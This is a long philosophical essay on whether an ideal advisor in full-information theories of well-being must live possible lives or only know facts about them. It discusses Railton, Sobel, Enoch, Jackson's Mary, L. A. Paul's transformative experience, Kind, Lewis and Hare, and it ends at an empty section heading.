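# Must an ideal advisor live other lives, or only know the facts about them?

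## What is an ideal advisor, and why must it be so well informed?

A person's ideal advisor is a version of her who is fully informed and makes no reasoning errors. Several philosophers have used this figure to explain well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. On their account, something is good for a person if her ideal advisor, thinking about her situation, would want her to want it. The term "ideal advisor" comes from *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995). Ideal advisor theories are one kind of full information account. On all such accounts, a person's good is what she would want, or want herself to want, if she were fully informed.

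This family of theories grew out of the desire theory of well-being, which in its simplest form equates a person's good with getting what she wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, counts the desire theory among the leading accounts of well-being today, with deep roots in both economics and philosophy. Its rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure is good for people, and objective theories, on which things like knowledge or friendship benefit people whether or not they care about them. Much of the desire theory's appeal comes from the idea, which Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that what is good for someone must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit a person by giving her things she will never care about.

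To determine which of several lives would be best for someone, an advisor has to know what each would be like. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have argued over whether anyone could know that, and whether knowing the facts about the lives would be enough or the advisor would have to live them.

### From desire to advice

The simple desire theory fits on one line:

> *x* is good for A if and only if A desires *x*.

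Suppose A wants to drink from the glass on the table because he thinks it holds water. It holds bleach. He wants to drink from it and doing so would be terrible for him, so the simple theory gives the wrong answer. The example comes from a post that the pseudonymous writer crazy88 co-wrote for the web forum LessWrong. The obvious amendment is to ask what A would want if he knew what was in the glass:

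> *x* is good for A if and only if A would desire *x* if A were fully informed.

This version also fails, in a more ordinary case. If someone wants to see a film but does not know when it starts, it would be good for her to look up the session times. Her fully informed counterpart already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so the amended theory implies that looking them up has no value. The same problem arises for anything that is worth doing only because one is ignorant, such as asking for directions or getting a second opinion. The theory bases what is good for the actual person on what her informed counterpart wants, even though the two have different needs.

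Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, saw this problem and changed the question. Take an actual person, A. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of his own body and mind, his circumstances, his history and the laws that govern them all. The result is A+. Railton does not ask what A+ wants for himself. A+ wants no more information, for example, because he knows there is none left to get. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition:

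> *x* is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's situation, would want A to want *x*.

The film-goer's advisor, who needs no timetable, can still want her to consult one.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want the fluids, and on Railton's account Lonnie's good here consists in what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

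Strictly, Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make it true that clear fluids are good for him. Lonnie-Plus forms his wish from those facts, but the wish itself does not make the fluids good. Railton compares the wish to a physicist's well-informed estimate of the chance that an atom will decay. The laws of physics explain the estimate, not the other way round. But the theory still uses the wish to pick out which facts matter, so there has to be a definite answer to what A+ would want. Railton argues from small cases that there is one. We are fairly sure how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned one thing about milk, and a long series of such changes might lead to A+. The argument works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

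The advice formula also raises a problem that the simpler versions did not have, because nothing so far guarantees that the advisor wishes the person well. Heathwood points out that an advisor might find his actual self's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and feel only disdain. Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent would make the account circular, since a benevolent advisor wants what is good for the person, and "good for the person" is the phrase under analysis. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also objects to the circularity and adds that Railton gives the advisor no rule for adjusting his own preferences to fit somebody less informed. The advisor would lack such a rule even if his knowledge were perfect.

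### What different authors ask the advisor to know

All these proposals descend from John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Sobel (2009) states the idea behind it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*: if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option does more for her well-being, whatever other properties the two may have. Mill's judges have authority because they know both options. Long before Mill, Plato argued that the philosopher's life has more pleasure than the sensualist's, on the grounds that the philosopher has tried both kinds of pleasure and prefers his own. Sidgwick (1907) called this reasoning "palpably inadequate".

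Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave the modern theory its first careful statement. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argues that what people desire is only their apparent good, which may turn out to be a "Dead Sea apple", dust and ashes in the eating. A man may drink champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he has foreseen the bad effects without having "fore-felt" them. Sidgwick therefore ties the desirable to what a person would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. This debate uses "perfect forecast" in the same sense, to mean a complete and accurate grasp of what an option would be like, including how it would feel.

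Sidgwick then extends the idea from single objects to a whole future. A man's good on the whole would be what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him, and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick appeals to what the man would desire now, not to whether he later regrets his choice, because some ways of living alter what people are inclined to desire. A man who never recovers from such a change may die without regret after "the life of a contented pig". Having lived a life can thus spoil a person's judgment of it as well as inform it. Sidgwick found his formula intelligible but too elaborate to be what people commonly mean by their good. In the end he thought it closer to common sense to treat the desire for one's good as having its own authority.

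John Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the passage Heathwood quotes, Rawls says that a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life for that person. This is the plan the person would choose after reflecting carefully, in light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each available plan.

Richard Brandt's 1979 version is more clinical. Loeb (1995) quotes his standard of "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic", and Murphy (1999) quotes the definition built on it, under which the desires that count are those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or arise from it. This is Brandt's name for confronting one's desires with repeated, vivid representations of relevant information. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor offered a post in Los Angeles,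 who should ask himself whether he would prefer it after that treatment. Brandt asks for less than the others in one respect because, as Rosati notes, he requires only the information that is available.

In his companion article "Facts and Values" (1986), Railton has the person contemplate his present situation from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed". The advisor must know an enormous amount on every account except Brandt's, and on all four he needs more than a list of true statements. Sidgwick's forecast is emotional, Rawls's planner considers what carrying out a plan would be like, and Brandt's representations and the knowledge of Railton's A+ are vivid. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, summarizes the common requirement by saying that the person must comprehend her possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively".

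### Why improve the desires at all?

Loeb thinks two intuitions draw people to these theories. The motivational one, already mentioned, is that a person's good must be able to move her. The epistemic one is that a person who knows more about her options is better placed to choose among them. Loeb doubts that any single theory can accommodate both. Railton gives a more everyday reason. Someone who wants a thing and wonders whether it is really good for her usually suspects that she knows too little about it, or that a few striking features have captivated her. Her worry would ease if she learned that, with full information, she would still want herself to want it, and deepen if she learned that she would not.

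The stock examples support idealising less strongly than they seem to. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie after unknowingly developing a severe allergy to cherries. An idealiser says that he would lose the craving if he knew. Heathwood replies that the simple theory can already handle the case. Eating the pie is good for him in itself, because he wants it so much, but bad for him all things considered, because the illness will frustrate many of his later desires. A similar reply works for the bleach and for Lonnie's milk. In each case the person is wrong about what something will cause, and one fact would correct him. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a related point against Railton. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health, so his case does not explain how the advisor determines what is good for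 someone in itself. Zhuang's own example is David, who is as miserable abroad as Lonnie and has not heard about a music festival near his apartment. The advisor might want David to want to go, since even someone who has never listened to music may be a person who would come to love it. But Zhuang doubts that Railton can say which facts about David settle the matter without either relying on David's present desires or losing any connection to him.

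Idealisation is most needed when a person has the wrong idea, or no idea, of what something is like. In one hypothetical case, Sobel would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. It seems that eating some would benefit him, but we couldn't tell this from his actual desires.

The philosopher David Enoch challenged the practice of idealizing desires in "Why Idealize?" (2005), and Sobel sets out the challenge at length. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to change her watch's battery or clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch's reading and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the reading determined the time, cleaning the watch would be pointless, because any reading would be right. A subjectivist about well-being believes that a person's desires make things good for her, and so must explain why those desires should be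 improved. If the improved desires are better at detecting what is good for her, then her good didn't depend on her desires, and subjectivism is false.

Enoch considers other answers that the idealiser might give. One is that informed desires give the right results, where actual desires plainly do not. Enoch replies that many theories could give the right results, and that a good theory needs something else in its favour. Another answer appeals to ordinary practice. People who are unsure about an option try to imagine it more fully, and trust the desires they have afterwards more than their earlier ones. Enoch thinks they do so because they tacitly believe in values independent of their desires, which a fuller imagination helps them to track. He concedes that an idealiser may keep the practice and openly discard that belief as a mistake. Sobel considers this a large concession, since Railton,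 Brandt and others offered their theories in that revisionary spirit.

Sobel accepts that idealising brings existing facts into focus, but he holds that these are facts about what the options would be like, not facts about value. His example is a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, check that she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case toothpaste spoils the first flavour. They can also run the test double-blind. How each flavour tastes to her is already a fact before anyone asks whether she wants more of it, and every precaution has a clear point without presupposing that one flavour is the right one for her to prefer.

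Desires formed in this way should have special authority because a desire that rests on a false picture, Sobel argues, is "not actually for the option as it is" but for the option as the person imagines it. Someone who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, with whom she would be miserable, wants an imagined marriage that she can't have. If an option is good for a person because she wants it, it matters whether she wants the option itself, and understanding it accurately ensures that she does. Subjectivists therefore have their own reason to require information, which doesn't depend on a prior list of goods.

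This seems a good answer to the watch, but it does not settle the dispute. An anonymous referee suggested to Sobel that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so tasting only teaches her the means to an end she already had. The philosopher Donald Hubin has built a theory on that model, in which a person's disappointment on getting a thing shows that she never intrinsically desired it, and idealised desires are unnecessary. Sobel replies that Enoch cannot use this theory, because Enoch demands a special justification from Hubin as well. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not refute Hubin. Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires, since their main idea is that a person's good must not be alien to the person she actually is. Sobel finds nothing alienating in a parent's "try it, you might like it", or in asking the locals which restaurants are good.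 Enoch was unpersuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel acknowledges a drawback to his defence. The best reason for idealising, he says, is that it promises a perfect forecast, and an idealisation that cannot promise this "loses this strong and intuitive rationale" to just that extent. The critics of full information accounts, among whom he counts Velleman, Rosati, Loeb and his own earlier self, all assumed that the forecast was the purpose of idealising. He mentions a fallback, on which informed desires have authority simply because a person with more true beliefs is more rational, but he doubts that idealisers had this in mind. Bernard Williams required only that the agent be free of false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she have completely accurate powers of imagination, so neither required her to know every truth. On the main rationale, then, an advisor must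 know accurately what each option would be like for the person to live, but could be ignorant of a great deal else and still be fit for the role.

### Two ways to supply the forecast

In reconstructing the theory, Shemmer separates two conditions that people tend to conflate when they say "fully informed". The first is that someone gives the agent full information about all the lives available to her, and that she can understand it. The second is that she has experienced those lives. Shemmer introduces the second condition with a choice between two films. To form a sensible desire about which to see, the agent needs to know how each would affect her, and Shemmer holds that only someone who has experienced the films could know that. Others would say that a person with a good enough imagination could know it from a good enough description.

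On the report model, the advisor learns about possible lives from descriptions, without living them. The descriptions can be as detailed as anyone likes, and the advisor can have powers of understanding and imagination as great as A+'s. Sidgwick writes of a man realising the consequences "in imagination" before he chooses, and this language fits the report model most easily.

On the experiential model, the advisor learns about possible lives by living them. Mill's competent judges, who are acquainted with both of the things they compare, are forerunners of this advisor. The ice-cream test is a simple example of the model. The taster learns about butter pecan by eating it rather than reading about it. Because she must eat one flavour before another, she has to rinse her palate between them, and the testers have to vary the order.

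## Can facts alone tell someone what a life is like?

The report model asks less of the advisor than the experiential model does. If descriptions are enough, the advisor never has to live anything, and nobody has to worry about which life comes first or how much of it the advisor remembers. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that descriptions are not enough. This was part of a larger case that the whole full information approach is "unworkable", which he made fifteen years before he defended idealising against Enoch. His argument against the report model has three premises and a conclusion:

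1. Some experiences reveal something that no description can convey to a person who has never had them.
2. How good some lives would be for a person depends partly on what those experiences would be like for her.
3. An advisor who does not know what they would be like can want the wrong life for her.
4. Therefore, an advisor who has only descriptions can want the wrong life for her.

An ideal advisor without an accurate forecast of what a life would be like can want the wrong life, just as an ordinary person can. This is possible even though these theories define a person's good by what the advisor wants, because a wish that rests on a false picture of a life isn't really for that life.

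The argument shows that an advisor who relies on descriptions could get some comparisons between lives wrong. It doesn't show that he would get most of them wrong, or that descriptions are useless. But even the possibility of some errors is a problem for a theory that defines a person's good across all the lives open to her.

### What Mary lacks in her room

The best-known support for Sobel's first premise is a thought experiment about the mind that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Her eyes work normally, but she has never seen a colour. She learns the complete science of colour from textbooks and black-and-white lectures, including everything that happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at something red. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she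 would learn what it is like to see red.

Jackson was attacking physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are. Only his starting point matters for the debate about advisors. According to *What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018), even most of Jackson's opponents accept that Mary can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it. Mary lacks this what-it-is-like knowledge despite having the best description of red anyone could write, so giving the advisor longer descriptions would not supply it either.

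The philosophers Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett deny that Mary learns anything, because they hold that she could already know, inside the room, what seeing red is like. If they are right, the first premise fails in what looked like its strongest case. Their view is easier to accept for an ideal advisor than for a human scientist, because Railton's A+ has unlimited powers of thought and could work out everything that follows from the physical facts. People who find it obvious that Mary would be surprised may be picturing someone who has read a great deal about colour, not someone who knows every physical fact and has worked out all the consequences. But nobody has yet shown how to infer the look of red from facts about wavelengths and neurons, and a defender of the report model would be relying on that inference.

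Most other physicalists agree that Mary gains something but disagree about what. Laurence Nemirow thought she gains the ability to imagine seeing red, and David Lewis added the abilities to recognise and recall the experience. On this view, known as the ability hypothesis, Mary learns no new fact, just as someone who learns to ride a bicycle need not learn a new fact about balance.

Even if the ability hypothesis is right and Mary is fully informed in her room, she still can't imagine a life in colour, so she lacks the emotional half of Sidgwick's "perfect forecast". An advisor who knew every fact could have the same gap, so the hypothesis doesn't rescue the report model. It does change how a theorist might fill the gap. As Kind explains Lewis's view, having the experience is the only way to acquire these abilities if we set aside "neurosurgery or magic". But an ideal advisor is imaginary,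 and philosophers have already given him unlimited powers of thought, so they could reasonably give him the ability to imagine red as well. He would need that ability in addition to the facts, but he wouldn't need to have lived in colour.

Other physicalists say that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, a man may know all week that his train leaves at noon, but start running only when he realises that it is noon now. Arguably he already knew the relevant fact, but not in a way that would make him act. An advisor might likewise know, in the vocabulary of neuroscience, exactly what grief does to a person, and be unmoved by it. These theories define a person's good by what the advisor wants, so a person's good could depend on the way in which the advisor knows the facts.

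On another view, being in contact with a quality such as redness is itself a kind of knowledge. Atiq (2021), in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, argues that this contact is more than a means to learning facts or gaining abilities. If so, an advisor given only all the facts and abilities would still lack some knowledge.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) runs through several of these views and says that the choice between them doesn't matter for her purposes, because on any of them Mary can't know what it is like to see red before she leaves her room. That is also enough for Sobel's first premise, provided that "something" in the premise can be an ability or a way of knowing as well as a fact. The choice matters only when someone tries to repair the advisor.

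### Paul on having a first child

Seeing red for the first time might leave Mary much the same person, apart from what she has learned. Other experiences change what people care about. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having an experience of that kind, and *personally transformative* if it changes her deeply, for example by replacing some of her core preferences.

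An experience can teach someone something new without changing their values. Durian, for example, is a fruit with a taste unlike anything most people have eaten, but trying it doesn't alter what they value. A less novel experience can still change someone's values. In *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, the philosopher Jennan Ismael (2019) describes someone with a dream job at the CIA who goes to a yoga class to support a friend with Parkinson's. Three months later, she is only staying in the job until she can afford her own studio. The class changes what she wants from life, though nothing about it need be as new to her as red is to Mary.

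Paul is most interested in experiences that do both. In *The Subjectively Enduring Self* (2016), she gives the example of a neural chip that would add a new, unknown sense but take away the sense of taste. She also discusses a person blind from birth who could have an operation to gain sight, though her main example is much more common.

A woman with no children is in a position to have one. As our culture encourages, she thinks about what it would be like to have a child and what it would be like to remain childless. Decision theory formalizes this procedure. She lists the possible outcomes of each choice, estimates each outcome's value and probability, and multiplies the two. She then makes the choice with the highest expected value. Her estimates can be rough, since Paul requires only what an ordinary reasoner could manage.

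Paul thinks the woman can't even roughly estimate what matters most here, the value of what it would be like for her to have her own child. She has never carried a child, given birth, or seen and touched her own newborn, and Paul holds that no other human experience is similar enough for her to project from. As a result, she also doesn't know which emotions and desires a child would bring, or what they would feel like to her. In the same way, before Mary sees red, she doesn't know whether it will delight or frighten her. Even if somebody told her that she would feel joy, she wouldn't know what it was like to feel joy while seeing red.

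Paul concludes that it isn't rational to decide for or against having a child on the basis of what it would be like. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* quotes her as calling the usual story about family planning "little more than pleasant fiction". She allows that a woman could rationally decide for other reasons, such as concern for the environment, as long as she isn't also weighing what parenthood would be like.

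Paul's argument is about how people make decisions, but it also raises a problem for ideal advisors, even though an ideal advisor is a standard and not a method for deciding. The childless woman's advisor might be a version of her who has read every parent's diary and every study of parenthood. If Paul is right, that advisor still doesn't know what it would be like for this woman to have a child.

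Paul's comparison with computer games helps show what descriptions leave out. In some games the player sees the scene through the character's eyes, while a small map in the corner shows the character from above as a moving dot. Either view tells the player where the character is. An advisor who works from descriptions has the equivalent of an excellent map of the woman's possible life, but can't see that life through her eyes.

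Parenthood can also change a person's preferences, which raises a separate difficulty that better knowledge of parenthood wouldn't remove. Suppose the advisor knows exactly what parenthood would be like for her, and that she would love it by the standards she would have afterwards, but that by her present standards it would be a poor exchange for her work and her freedom. She still has to compare the two lives by one set of preferences or the other, and knowing what parenthood would be like doesn't settle which.

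### Learning the value of an experience from other people

In the most direct reply to Paul, *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) accept that the woman can't know in advance what having a child is like, but argue that she can still estimate how good it would be for her. What an experience is like differs from how valuable it is, since two people can have the same taste in their mouths and only one of them enjoy it. She can therefore learn about the value of an experience without having it, by asking people, watching how they behave, or considering similar experiences of her own.

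In an example from Dougherty and his co-authors, Mary reads about the Mystery Closet, a funfair attraction that gives each visitor an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would clearly be rational for her to go in. Uniform testimony can also count against an experience. Dougherty and his co-authors have never undergone extreme torture, but they are confident that they should refuse to go through it for a couple of dollars.

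They also point out that Paul's argument, if it worked, would make decision theory useless for almost every decision, because almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience. If someone asks Mary on a first date, for example, there is a small chance that accepting will eventually lead to parenthood, so she would need to put a value on parenthood before she could rationally say yes.

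I think this is a good reply on behalf of prospective parents.

Evidence about how other people reacted to an experience is less useful to an ideal advisor than to someone deciding for herself. Suppose Mary reads that half of the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. She should be 50 percent confident that she would enjoy it, and she can decide on that basis. But eating durian would either be good for Mary or not, and the advisor's wish has to determine which. An advisor who is only 50 percent confident can't do that, and can only recommend a gamble.

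Testimony is also open to dispute when it concerns a whole way of life. Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, discusses impairments that seem horrible to people who don't have them, although people who do have them tend not to report that their lives are horrible. One response is that outsiders imagine these lives badly. Another is that the people living them have adapted their preferences to their circumstances, so their reports are suspect. The second response resembles Sidgwick's worry about the contented pig. Someone who collects testimony still has to decide how far to trust it, and more testimony of the same sort won't settle that.

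But the ideal advisor can do much better than a survey. Mary's version of Railton's A+ could work out from Mary's taste receptors and psychology that Mary would love durian. Paul comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where she allows that Jackson's Mary, with her complete science, might know which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul sets the possibility aside because ordinary people don't have such a science, but an ideal advisor would have one.

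This is probably the best defence of the report model. The advisor doesn't know what durian tastes like, but he can predict what Mary would want if she did know, and he can want that for her. But he then takes his verdict from a version of Mary who has tasted the fruit, and her preference is the one with authority. This may not bother Railton, who already treats the advisor's wish as a reflection of facts about the person. Still, the report model works only if there is a definite answer to what an experienced advisor would want. It is easy to believe there is one for a fruit, but for two whole lives it depends on whether anyone could experience both and compare them fairly.

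### Building on related experience

Other critics say that Paul underestimates what people can know in advance. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a blog post, observes that many prospective parents have already helped look after children as older siblings, aunts or uncles. It adds that people choosing whether to have a second or third child already know what being a parent is like. The point about later children is correct, but Paul's argument concerns the first. She also denies that time with nieces and nephews is enough, so the disagreement is about how much a person can infer from experiences she has had about those she hasn't.

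Kind thinks a person can use imagination to extend her past experience a long way. A hiker who has never walked the Lost Palms Oasis trail in California, but has walked other desert trails and seen pictures of oases, can add to and subtract from those memories until she knows what this walk would be like. Kind calls this "imaginative scaffolding". She doubts that there is a clear boundary between new kinds of experience and new instances of old kinds. A climber who has already used ice axes and oxygen masks on Kilimanjaro and elsewhere has had most of the experiences that make up an Everest climb, even though climbers say that Everest changed their lives in ways they couldn't have foreseen.

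Kind's main example is parental love. Someone who has never felt it may have loved her parents, her friends, a partner or a dog. Kind sees no reason why a person couldn't use these experiences to imagine loving a child, as some people do with romantic love before they first fall in love. Many people get it wrong, but on her view that may only show that they are not very good at imagining, which is a skill that takes practice. Most people give up on imagining parental love after a few minutes. Kind mentions the inventor Nikola Tesla, who ran his machines in his head before he built them, and the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who tested her cattle-handling equipment by imagining it from a cow's point of view.

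These examples show that some people can imagine far more accurately than others, but they are weaker evidence that people can imagine feelings they have never had. Tesla and Grandin were predicting how equipment would work, and they could check their predictions by building it. Kind reports that some people in her audiences had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children and said they got it pretty much right. But there were only a few of them, and they were judging their earlier imaginings from memory.

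Kind admits that Mary may be an exception, because nothing in a black-and-white life seems close enough to red. But she draws on Churchland to suggest how Mary might still be able to imagine it. Many untrained listeners hear a chord as a single sound, while a trained musician can hear the notes in it and can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes. Nobody knows whether colours have a similar hidden structure, but if they do, Mary might be able to imagine red by combining parts she already knows.

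Ismael agrees that Mary is a poor model for most life choices, but for a different reason. Mary learns what she wanted to know by seeing red once. Someone wondering whether to marry, or to move from Tucson to New York, wants to know about a life of emotions and habits that build up over years. That knowledge comes in degrees, and people improve it by reading novels, travelling, and going through things with their friends. Ismael acknowledges that it is still easy to be badly wrong about other people's inner lives.

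She also points out a problem for a simple version of the experiential model. What a day is like depends on the history of the person living it, so an advisor who sampled a single day from a life would not experience it as that person does. An advisor who tried parenthood for a weekend would learn what a weekend with a child is like for a visitor rather than for a parent.

### Full acquaintance in imagination

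David Lewis's own theory of value lies between the report model and the experiential model. Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, online since 2009), proposes that a thing of the right kind counts as a value exactly when people like us would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He then asks which conditions are ideal, and his answer is full imaginative acquaintance. Lewis was writing about value in general. Applied to one person's good, his proposal becomes roughly this:

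> *x* is good for A if and only if A would value *x* if A were fully acquainted with *x* in imagination.

A doesn't have to live the life or know every fact about it. If she is considering life as a lighthouse keeper, she has to grasp from the inside what the isolation would be like, but she needn't know how old the lighthouse is. The proposal also fits how people behave. In discussing it, Sobel notes that people are most willing to treat desires as authoritative in matters of mere taste, where it is unusually easy to become well informed.

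This relies heavily on imagination, and Lewis himself thought imagination could do only so much unaided. Kind quotes his remark that experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to find out what something is like. If so, A can become fully acquainted with a life in colour only if she has already seen colours, or if we grant her the ability to imagine them. Kind's scaffolding would reduce the number of experiences A needs to have had, but she would still need some, and two people with different histories would have different experiences to build from.

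Having the materials isn't enough either, because A would have to imagine lives that last for decades. Paul notes that people easily imagine the next half-minute through their own eyes, but tend to picture themselves in the more distant future as an observer would. She cites work by the psychologists Emily Pronin and Lee Ross, who found a similar shift in how people picture their past selves, even at a distance of a day. A would have to overcome this tendency for every year of every life. She would also have to imagine how each life would feel to someone it had shaped, which may be quite different from how it would feel to her now. And she would still need many facts. However vividly the woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart pictures the marriage, she will picture it wrongly unless she knows that the two of them are incompatible.

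If A can do all this, it is hard to say how imagining a life differs from living it. Kind asks whether a person who successfully imagines a new kind of love produces that same feeling in herself, and leaves the question open. If she does, an advisor who imagines ten years of grief in full has gone through something very like ten years of grief, and Lewis's proposal becomes a version of the experiential model. If she doesn't, the imagined life leaves something out, and Lewis's defender has to explain why the missing part would make no difference to what A wants. A further question is whether knowing what a life is like improves anyone's judgement of it.

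### Facts that experience can hide

Living a life can also leave someone ignorant of facts about it. Suppose a man believes he has a faithful wife and loyal friends, but his wife has deceived him for twenty years, his friends know and laugh at him, and he dies without finding out. Now suppose a second life that feels exactly the same to him, in which his wife and friends are what they seem. An advisor who lived both lives just as the man would live them could not tell them apart, but an advisor who was simply told about the wife's deception could.

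Some philosophers would say that the advisor has missed nothing important. Sumner (1996) describes a form of hedonism on which a person's life is going well if and only if he experiences it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. On that view the two lives are equally good for the man. An ideal advisor theorist can't assume this, because on his theory the better life is the one the man would want for himself if he were informed. Many people want their spouses to be faithful, not merely to believe that they are. If the man is one of them, the second life is better for him, and his advisor has to know about the deception to prefer that life. The same goes for a mathematician whose celebrated proof contains an error that nobody ever notices.

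If the advisor were told about the affair while living the man's life, he would find out what it is like to be a husband who knows, which is a different and much worse experience. He has to live the life in ignorance and learn the facts at some other time, whether he remembers each life as he goes on to the next or forgets it until the end. Imagining a life has an advantage over living it, because someone can imagine it from the inside while keeping in mind what the person living it doesn't know. People watching *Othello* can feel Othello's jealousy while knowing that Desdemona is faithful.

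## Does having lived a life make someone a better judge of it?

Suppose two women spend ten years in the same strict convent and then leave. Both know what it is like to get up for prayers at three in the morning in January and to go months without a private conversation. One calls those the best years of her life, while the other thinks she wasted her youth. Neither can settle the disagreement by appealing to her experience, because the other woman lived the same life.

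People who trust experience usually believe both that living a life teaches a person how it feels and that it makes her a better judge of what that life is worth. Jackson's example of Mary, who learns what red looks like only when she sees it, supports at most the first claim. Mill needs both, because he relies on which pleasure his competent judges prefer, not only on how they describe each one.

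The convent may well have felt different to the two women, perhaps because only one of them liked silence, and someone who trusts experience could explain their disagreement that way. But a single person can also disagree with herself. A woman can love the convent while she is there and regret it at sixty, even though she remembers perfectly well how much she loved it. She can't tell from her memory of the feeling which of her two verdicts to trust.

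### Hare on knowing another person's suffering

The British philosopher R. M. Hare offered a way to get from the first claim towards the second. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that nobody can fully know what another person's suffering is like without acquiring a preference about it. Part of what it is like to have a bad toothache is wanting it to stop. An observer who represents the toothache to himself in full represents the wanting too, and Hare held that he can't then be indifferent to the thought of being in the sufferer's place. If he claims to know exactly how much it hurts, but says he wouldn't mind having the same pain and the same wish to be rid of it, we would doubt that he really knows. Hare extended the claim to preferences in general, roughly as follows:

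> An observer who fully knows how strongly someone wants something also wants, just as strongly, to get it if he were in that person's position with that person's wants.

Hare regarded this as a conceptual truth, not a generalisation about human psychology. Allan Gibbard, discussing the argument in 1988, called the claim the Conditional Reflection Principle. If it is true, an advisor who completely grasped a life would not need to evaluate it separately, because grasping it would already involve having the relevant wishes.

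The principle covers only what a person would want for himself if he were in someone else's position, so a sadist can satisfy it. He may understand his victim's pain very well and hate the thought of being the victim, yet carry on. Hare needed a separate argument to get from the principle to concern for other people, namely that moral judgments apply equally to everyone in the same position.

The condition raises a different problem for an ideal advisor. Suppose he is comparing a woman's life as a nun with her life as a lawyer. As a nun she would want above all to stay in the convent, and as a lawyer she would want to become a partner in her firm. An advisor who fully represented both lives would acquire both wishes, but each is about what should happen to her within one life, and neither is a preference between the two lives. Hare was a utilitarian who wanted to satisfy people's preferences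 as far as possible, so he could compare how strong the wishes are. But telling her to follow the stronger wish may be bad advice.

### The heroin addict's enthusiasm

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of this when considering whether Sobel's objections to ideal advisors also count against his own proposal for machines that act on people's idealised wishes. A version of Yudkowsky addicted to heroin would think heroin was "an absolutely great idea". An advisor should know that, and how overpowering the motivation would be. Yudkowsky denies that this knowledge would give the advisor any reason to supply him with heroin.

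An advisor who lived as an addict would learn how the drug and the craving feel, which would be useful to him and might make him more determined to keep the person away from the drug. But he would also acquire a craving, which would change him without adding to what he knows.

The example is also a problem for Hare's principle. A former addict, who has felt the craving, might ask his brother to lock him in the house if he relapses, however much he begs. He is thinking about the situation the principle describes, in which he has an addict's wants, and he wants those wants to go unsatisfied. Hare could reply that the man no longer fully represents the craving to himself, because if he did, he would want it satisfied. But if every failure to share a preference counts as a failure to know it, no example could count against the principle. "Fully knowing" a craving would then mean being in its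 grip, and it's not clear why anyone would want an advisor to know it in that way.

Yudkowsky suggests that the advisor should instead judge future experiences by the person's present values, which include how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later. This handles the heroin case and also Sobel's pineapple case, since someone who has never wanted pineapple may still want to eat things he would enjoy. Yudkowsky admits that the suggestion moves Sobel's difficulty elsewhere more than it answers him, and the difficulty returns with experiences such as parenthood, which can change what a person cares about most. If his present values always decide the matter, he can never learn from experience that they were too narrow.

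Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis defending a desire theory of well-being, questions whether experience gives anyone special authority to judge a life. He can't see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". He thinks an advisor would need to know many truths about a life to judge it, but wouldn't need to take up the viewpoint of the person living it.

Tupa's view is hard to accept for severe pain. Someone in agony doesn't seem to learn a neutral fact about how agony feels and then decide whether it is bad. The view is more plausible for most of what fills a life. A lighthouse keeper may know what it is like to see nobody for a month and still wonder whether it is good for him. Jefferson (2019) argues in *The Moral Significance of Empathy* that empathy is an important input into rational deliberation, not an alternative to it, which leaves room for both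 kinds of case. An advisor could likewise feel what a life is like and still have to decide how much weight to give that feeling.

### How dialysis patients feel, and how healthy people expect them to feel

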